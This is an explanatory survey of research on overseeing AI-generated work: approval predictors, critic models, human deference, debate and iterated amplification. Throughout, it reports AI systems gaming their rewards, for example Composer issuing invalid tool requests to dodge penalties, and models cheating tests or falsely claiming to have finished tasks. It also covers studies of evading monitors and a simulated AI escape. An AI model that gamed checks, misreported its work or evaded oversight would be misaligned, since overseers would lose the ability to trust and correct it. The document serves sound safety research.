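*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from separate experiments. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluator's top rating. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, between about 4% and 10%. These figures do not show how many readers came to believe something false.

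In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Composer, Cursor's commercial coding model, learned to exploit its reward. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. The training system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stop edits from becoming steadily rarer.

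Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks faster than a simulation does, because they are trying to get something done. The argument is convincing for failures that users run into quickly. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a flaw that causes trouble a year later would not affect it.

Researchers have also begun to train models to propose research ideas that a learned judge prefers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge for each researcher on that person's ratings of 2,000 ideas.

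Gu and colleagues expected that a model could earn high scores with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody had run. So they had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the judge scored it, and they subtracted points for weaknesses such as unsupported claims and impractical studies. Two doctoral researchers preferred the resulting ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but these margins are too small to rule out chance. The comparisons also measure only preference, so they cannot show whether the ideas would work.

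Even careful safeguards may miss unusual exploits. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports many forms of reward hacking in this kind of training. In one, the model left out the scientific idea, and the judge filled it in while reasoning.

### Judging an answer before solving the problem

A judge that starts from a finished answer may check only whether it looks right. In Zhou's main experiment, a model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. He suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

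Judges from two other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. A panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted at least 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Adding models to a screen may therefore protect a company less than it expects, especially if the company also trains on their verdicts.

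How far the judge can overstate accuracy depends on how often the answers are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$(1-a)f-am \;\le\; 1-a$$

The judge can overstate accuracy most on work that the agents often get wrong. If 95% of the answers are correct, it can overstate accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, but if 20% are correct, it can do so by up to 80. When Zhou let the model reason normally, the model's accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only about 9 points.

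Zhou's remedy makes the judge write down its own answer before it uses the one under review. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, compared with about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but it made little use of that ability when it already had an answer to look at. In another run, Zhou based the reward on whether an answer matched one that the judge had worked out without seeing it. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and training did not make the errors more convincing.

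The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters but slightly increased it for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research. Training does not always inflate the judge's acceptance rate. It did so in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another family.

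A code reviewer could apply the same idea by writing down what a change should do, or a few tests for it, before opening the code. This would not correct a mistake that the reviewer shares with the author.

### Are errors in AI research harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-generated alignment research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if no system deliberately sabotages the work. They also doubt that existing oversight methods, or training on easier tasks, will be enough to prevent such errors.

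Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

One reason is that training on human feedback optimises research to look correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The filtering example shows how selection alone can have this effect, and Zhou's experiments show that training can make errors more convincing to model judges. The evidence that training has this effect on human reviewers is weaker because of the problems with Wen and colleagues' study. Human researchers also write to satisfy referees, but they receive far fewer verdicts than a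 model can in training.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) did find that human and AI-generated code had different kinds of defects. The AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive, but had more unused constructs, hardcoded debugging and high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems.

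AI errors that differ from human ones are not always harder to find. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also found different defects in human and AI-generated code, but it did so with standard analysis tools that any company could run. The faults in the two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, such as small datasets and overgeneralised conclusions, are common in human research too. Researchers could test directly whether AI errors are harder to find by giving reviewers human and AI errors of similar severity and comparing how many of each they found.

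AI research may also be more correlated than human research, because many agents share the same weights and training data. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they are all wrong whenever it is, the chance is at least 10%. A predictor that scores one paper at a time could not detect this shared dependence, even if every paper deserved approval on its own. Human researchers share assumptions too, so it is unclear how much more correlated the agents' work would be. Correlation can also help reviewers, because once they find an error in one paper, they know what to look for in the others.

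AI systems can also produce far more research than people can. At the same error rate, more research contains more errors, and reviewers may have to hurry. This is already a problem in software, where most AI-generated pull requests receive no review. But volume does not make any individual error harder to recognise. A company can still have reviewers study a random sample carefully, instead of skimming everything, to learn how often its agents make errors that careful reviewers can find.

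The least tested reason is that aligning much more capable systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study had a mild version of this problem when they relied on a few tests to judge complicated programs. A machine can check a formal proof, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need, and conceptual arguments have no comparable check.

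## Labels from reviewers helped by AI critiques

A company can improve an approval predictor by training it on better verdicts. For example, an AI model, the *critic*, can point out possible flaws in each artifact before a person judges it. The predictor then learns *assisted approval*, the verdict a person gives with this help. It can learn to reject artifacts with flaws that reviewers used to miss, provided the reviewers can tell which of the critic's complaints are right.

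### How the loop works

The company starts with a sample of perhaps two thousand changes, because its engineers cannot review everything this carefully. The critic lists possible problems in each change, ideally with the relevant lines and an input that would make the code fail. An engineer reads the change, checks the listed problems, and approves or rejects the change. The company trains the predictor on these verdicts and uses it to score the thousands of changes that nobody reads. When the company's agents begin to produce new kinds of work, the engineers label a new sample.

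The predictor is still trained with log loss to learn how often reviewers approve. The best prediction changes from $h(x)$, the approval rate of unaided reviewers, to $h_a(x)$, the approval rate of reviewers who have seen a critique.

Suppose the critic makes at most one complaint about each change. Let $u$ be the chance that a reviewer objects without help, $r$ the chance that the critic makes a complaint, and $v$ the chance that the reviewer accepts the complaint after checking it. If these are independent, the chance that an assisted reviewer rejects the change is

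$$1-h_a = u+(1-u)\,r\,v$$

The table applies this to the timing bugs and privacy leaks from the earlier example. It also adds a flaw that is harder to confirm, a test that is supposed to measure a model's honesty but doesn't. Every complaint about a sound change describes a flaw that isn't there. All the figures are hypothetical.

| | Timing bug | Privacy leak | Invalid honesty test | Sound change |
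|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects without help | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Critic makes a complaint | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Reviewer accepts the complaint | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer objects with help | 78% | 73% | 13% | 8% |
| Approval predicted by an ideal model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The critic removes the reviewers' blind spot for privacy leaks. No method that uses only their unaided verdicts could do this. The critic finds invalid honesty tests as often as it finds privacy leaks, but this barely affects the labels, because reviewers accept a true complaint about such a test no more often than an invented one. If they accepted every complaint, they would reject 81% of the invalid tests and about a third of the sound work. The labels would then mostly record the critic's opinion, which the company could get without the engineers' reviews.

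### An early test on summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether critiques help people find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. Some labelers saw eight critiques written by a model and others saw none. For some summaries, the writer had deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw and later checked whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found 27% of these flaws without critiques and 45% with them.

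The assisted labelers did not seem to be accepting many bad suggestions. The writers considered 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers. With help, labelers found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A predictor trained on the assisted ratings would learn a stricter standard.

The assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took people about ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks. They mention training on assisted evaluations as a possible next step but did not try it.

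A critic can help only if it can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's ability to produce a good answer, to recognise a flawed one, and to explain the flaw. They measured all three by the quality of the resulting answers:

- For production, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For recognition, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it judged less likely to contain a flaw.
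- For explanation, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how valid and severe each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the milder one.

If a model's recognition of flaws leads to better answers than its explanations do, the model may be detecting problems that it cannot explain to a person. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap on summaries and a logic puzzle, but explanations led to better answers on addition and a reading test. The gap on summaries was no smaller in larger models. Part of it may have little to do with flaws the model detects but cannot explain, since a model could learn to recognize the writing style of labelers who tend to write poor summaries. These models were also from 2022, and the newer ones that Ebadian and colleagues tested could often explain a planted flaw correctly.

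### Critics for code

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code. To train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, they paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, describe it as if reporting it in a code review, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. When they ranked critiques of code without a known bug, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. This suggests that people have some difficulty confirming critiques even of short programs.

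McAleese and colleagues tested the critic models on inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to those written by people 63% of the time on natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Neither set contains natural bugs that people had missed, which are the ones a company would most want assisted labels to cover.

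The AI critics reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were more thorough than critiques people wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's originals, but they contained fewer reports of nonexistent bugs. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false claims.

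A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted quality} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $k$ produces longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but include more invented ones. People working with the critic achieved a better balance between these errors than the critic alone did at any setting of $k$. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training labels.

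The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless", and sent those with a reported problem to another person along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people, because the critic selected the answers in the first group, which may have had more flaws to begin with. But selecting doubtful approvals is useful in itself, and a company could do the same with its old code reviews.

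McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on assisted labels, because training one model with critiques and another without them would have been expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would produce a better model, and warn that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own.

### Critics in training and in daily use

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a model, the verifier, to list a proof's errors and predict its grade. The verifier could earn full reward by correctly predicting a low grade while inventing the errors, so the researchers had experts grade its lists too, and trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real. When they added this check to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its lists rose from 0.85 to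 0.96, as scored by the second model, and its predicted grades stayed equally accurate.

As the proofs became harder to grade, the verifier examined each one several times to show the experts possible errors. Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported error was easier than finding one, and in the last two rounds of training they used models for both. A proof received a low grade if a majority of checks confirmed each of enough reports from the verifier, and full marks if no report of an error was confirmed this way. Shao and colleagues say these automatic grades agreed well with the experts' judgements. According to human experts, the proof-writing model they trained against the verifier solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

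This is good evidence that the loop can work for proofs, because people rather than the verifier judged the final result. But Shao and colleagues did not compare assisted labels with unaided ones, so we don't know how much the assistance contributed. And once people have left the loop, a flawed proof gets a label of full marks if the verifier never reports its error.

Critics have also become part of ordinary code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole project and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these abilities.

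Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a comment is worth showing if

$$p\,B > K+(1-p)\,F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is right, $B$ the cost that it would save, $K$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would cost 100 minutes and a false alarm costs 5. If checking the comment takes 10 minutes, it is worth showing when it has at least a 14% chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, the chance has to be at least 62%. A critic therefore has to be much more reliable when its complaints are hard to confirm.

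Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, though some of the changes may have been unnecessary. Trębacz and colleagues recommend a more sensitive reviewer for training a coding model, where false alarms matter less. A company collecting assisted labels might also want a sensitive AI reviewer, but its engineers have to check every comment.

### When reviewers defer to the model

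Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of its issues and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They found no more high-severity problems than developers who worked without the AI review, whose comments covered much more varied parts of the code. A critic can turn reviewers' random errors into shared ones, because reviewers who would have looked in different places now all overlook whatever it missed.

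*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against expecting too much of assisted verdicts. Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, the people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works while people know things that the model does not, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes about things they don't know.

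The reanalysis is inconclusive because people may have asked more questions when they found a problem hard, which would also make long conversations less successful. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not cover the 2022 study's other task, reading comprehension.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants were likely to know the answers. The model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so someone who always agreed with them would have scored 75%. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, a large gain, but still significantly below 75%. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better on the questions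 the model had got wrong.

In the second experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

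In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the experiment, when participants earned an extra $15 for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants who confirmed any of GPT-4's claims may have trusted its conclusion more as a result. Similarly, an engineer who confirms three correct statements about a code change may trust a fourth that is wrong.

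Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but a company should at least compare the verdicts of assisted reviewers with those of unaided reviewers and with the model's own verdicts.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results are only weak evidence about "the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, and some participants may not have tried very hard. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points on GPT-4's lists would have guided a non-expert's research productively. Neither experiment used a critic that pointed out specific flaws in a piece of work. The participants also lacked the relevant expertise, whereas a code reviewer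 usually has some and can often run the code. The results are better evidence that people defer to a model than that critiques fail.

### What to show the reviewer

The risk of deference depends partly on how the company presents the critique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern that a persuasive explanation may lead people to always defer to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested different kinds of help with people checking factual statements written by Google's Gemini.

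One study focused on the 280 statements about which an AI fact-checker was least confident. People judged 69.3% of these correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from sources. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people more when the fact-checker was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. For code review, this suggests that a critic should show the suspicious line and an input that makes it fail, but not recommend rejecting the change.

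When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the raters had gained practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved the raters' accuracy. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were with no help. A company that never retests its assisted review could end up with worse labels than its engineers would give unaided.

### Flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm

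AI critiques can help people catch flaws they would otherwise miss when those flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the study mentioned earlier in which 45 scientists rated AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, includes the scientists' comments on AI reviewers that had read a paper's code. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. In another case, checking the code fully confirmed a complaint about data leakage, where information that a model should not have reaches it during training or testing. A reviewer may have to read an entire project to find such a leak, but perhaps only a few lines to confirm it.

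One of the scientists used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to check a complaint. This is sensible if the tool runs a test whose result a person can understand. If the person only asks it for a second opinion, the label depends on two models that may make the same mistake.

Checking a critique is not always easier than judging the original work. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people agreed about which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. A company can test whether its own engineers can tell true critiques from false ones. It can plant flaws in some changes, then show the engineers true critiques of those changes mixed with plausible but false critiques of sound changes. If the engineers accept true and false critiques equally often for some kind of flaw, their judgement adds nothing to the critic's on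 that kind, and training on more of their verdicts about it will not help.

Nor does a clearer critique help when the evidence does not exist yet, as with the aether in 1880.

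## Debate and splitting the task into parts

A critique helps only if the reviewer can tell whether it is right, and some flaws take more than one step to confirm. Two methods try to divide this checking into steps that a person can do. In *debate*, two AI models argue about an artifact until they have narrowed their dispute to one small point. In *decomposition*, a person splits the question into smaller ones and combines AI models' answers to them. A company could train its approval predictor on verdicts from either method.

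### A debate about one code change

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two models. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins.

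Suppose an agent has changed how a shop's software updates customers' account balances, and two models debate whether the change is safe to merge. The defender argues that it is. The challenger argues that the shop could lose a payment if two arrive at the same moment. The engineer judging the debate can't easily tell which model is right, because the change covers forty files and she has never worked on this part of the project.

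The defender replies that the code locks the account before writing a new balance, so two payments cannot be written at once. The challenger replies that the code reads the old balance before it takes the lock. A second payment could change the balance after the first has read it, and the first would then overwrite that change. The dispute now depends on whether line 212, which reads the balance, comes before the lock, and the engineer can check that by looking at the code. If the code read the balance again after taking the lock, the defender could point to that line and win.

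The engineer has followed a single line of argument and ignored everything else someone might say about the forty files, as Irving and colleagues intend. Switching to a different objection halfway through counts as admitting defeat, so the challenger has a reason to start with its strongest one. If that objection fails, weaker ones would probably fail too.

### Why honesty should win

Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the change is sound, the defender should have a good reply to every objection. If it is flawed, the challenger should have an objection that the defender cannot answer. For a debate of two statements about a question $q$, the defender can win if

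$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here $x$ is the defender's statement, $y$ is the challenger's reply, and $H$ is the judge, who returns 1 when siding with the defender. The defender needs one statement $x$ for which $H$ returns 1 for every reply $y$. Longer debates add alternating statements.

When the debaters disagree about a long calculation, they can find the error by repeated halving. Suppose the calculation has a million steps. The defender states the result at the halfway point, and the challenger says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step remains for the judge to check.

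Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters and a reliable judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers is limited to the class NP, which is probably much smaller. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since real models are not perfect debaters and people are not reliable algorithms.

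"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. When it could change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. Debaters in a code review should likewise be able to quote only lines that exist.

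An engineer is a less predictable judge than an image classifier. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a correct argument because it contradicts something they already believe. When most engineers wrongly think that a certain library is safe to use from several processes at once, debate can correct the error only if the judge is open to correction and the challenger can change the judge's mind within a few short statements.

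### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Halving works only if the challenger knows which half contains the mistake. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, which they call the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

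Barnes and Christiano illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of these two claims about factors must be false, but identifying which requires knowing something about where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. In the physics debates, however, they saw no obvious way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

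A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this until the argument has so many parts that any one is very likely to be true.

Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is false. The honest challenger knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the mistake. A judge who checks ten steps has a 1% chance of finding it. A dishonest challenger could make the same complaint about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge's ten checks would nearly always find no mistake in either case. One honest physics argument had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. The two sides' probabilities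 for its final claims differed by at most four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on those claims, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

They conclude that people should trust only arguments short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them. Many bugs can be shown without searching a long argument for a flaw, because the challenger can give an input that makes the program fail. The search is more likely to be a problem when a company needs assurance that no failure is possible, for example when it relies on a long argument that a payment system stays correct whatever order its messages arrive in.

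### Estimating each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, splits its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each step is true. The prover then picks a step and marks its estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

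In the thousand-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. Those estimates are consistent with one false step, which is enough to reject the conclusion. To win, the prover must show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it cannot do so reliably because it can't locate the flaw either.

The new rules make debate harder for some honest provers. Even if all thousand steps are true, the estimator can still give each one a probability of 99.9%, and the prover has to convince the judge that the right figure is 100%. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Under this and other conditions, the prover does best by answering correctly. The honest physics argument might not be stable enough, because it depended on differences of a few percentage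 points.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), introduced a debate that an honest model could win with limited computing power. In that version, the debaters must do about as much work as it would take to go through the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The prover-estimator version needs much less work when the argument is very stable. These results are theorems about idealised players, so they do not show how often real arguments about code or research are stable.

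### Building a verdict from smaller questions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018. A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The researchers then train the model on the original question and the combined answer. The improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

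For the payment change, an engineer might ask which parts of the code write to a balance, whether each part takes the lock before writing, and whether it reads the balance before or after taking the lock. If the change touches many files, the model may have to split these questions again.

Repeating the cycle quickly increases the amount of work behind each answer. Suppose the first model imitates one person thinking for ten minutes, and in every later round a person thinks for ten minutes and asks the latest model ten questions. An answer then reflects 11 ten-minute sessions of thinking in the second round, 111 in the third and 1,111 in the fourth. Mistakes can build up at the same rate. If each session independently has a 1% chance of containing an error that spoils the answer, an answer built from 111 sessions is wrong 67% of the time, unless people or models catch some of the errors.

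*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. The company trains simpler assistants to help a person judge a harder task. One might trace where a balance changes, and another might look for ways that two processes could interfere. People can judge the assistants' work more easily than the whole change, so they can train them with ordinary feedback. They then use the assistants' help to judge the agent that writes the code.

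Amplification depends on someone asking the right questions. If a change affects five thousand functions, an engineer may never ask about the one that fails, whereas a challenger in a debate can name it. Irving and colleagues suggest training the question-asking model to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would bring the two methods closer. Obfuscation affects amplification too. According to Barnes and Christiano, people may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and may be unable to tell without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

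### From the long procedure to a cheap predictor

These methods are too slow for people to apply to four thousand changes a night. A company could instead apply one of them to a sample of two hundred and train a predictor on the results. The predictor would learn how likely the whole procedure is to approve a change, so it would also predict approval for any flawed changes that the procedure tends to let through.

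Irving and colleagues suggest replacing the judge with a model that reads the debate and predicts the person's verdict. Models still have to debate each change, but people judge only a few. They argue that this predictor can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. A predictor that sees only the code change would need less compute, but it would have to recognise the problem with line 212 without a challenger to point it out.

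### Does debate produce better labels?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. The test used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests or known solutions gave the true labels.

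The stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it as the proposer, and chose whether to agree or disagree as the critic. The weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which only the proposer argued, and a setup in which the judge saw the solution with no arguments. On their own, the stronger models could solve about 60% to 74% of the problems, and the judges could solve between 13% and 65%.

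Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by averaging two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Full debate compared with one-sided advice | Critic's opening compared with the answer alone |
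|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. Compared with one-sided advice, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often. Chance could explain the differences in the last two pairs, although the tests were too small to rule out gains of a few points.

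In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. People who consult an AI assistant can come to defer to it in the same way.

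The gain depended heavily on the judge. The first pair's gain over one-sided advice fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge, and to 3.3 with a judge as large as the debaters. In both cases the judge was better at assessing solutions without a critic, so a critic helped it less.

The experiment is weaker evidence for debate as Irving and colleagues imagined it than these gains suggest. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the critic's opening statement, so the judges were in effect using a single critique. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's, so a company could have got labels of similar quality by asking the critic directly. A judge is more valuable when the critic might be trying to mislead, but Elasky and colleagues did not train the models to win debates. They also did not use human judges, train anything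 on the labels, or test work such as research proposals. They say that the benefit may extend to such work but that their results do not show it.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

A debate that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the debaters may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this happens, using games in which one model tries to evade the oversight of another. They gave each model a rating in each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

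$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

A model's rating in a game does not have to rise as fast as its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In debates about factual questions, more capable debaters were no better at convincing a given judge of a false answer, while more capable judges did better. This is encouraging, although judges hardly improved with ability on another set of questions. In a game about hidden malicious code, the attackers' ratings rose faster than the overseers'.

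Engels and colleagues then used these trends to project how often oversight would succeed if the most capable model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated AI system's attempt to escape from its company | 9.4% |

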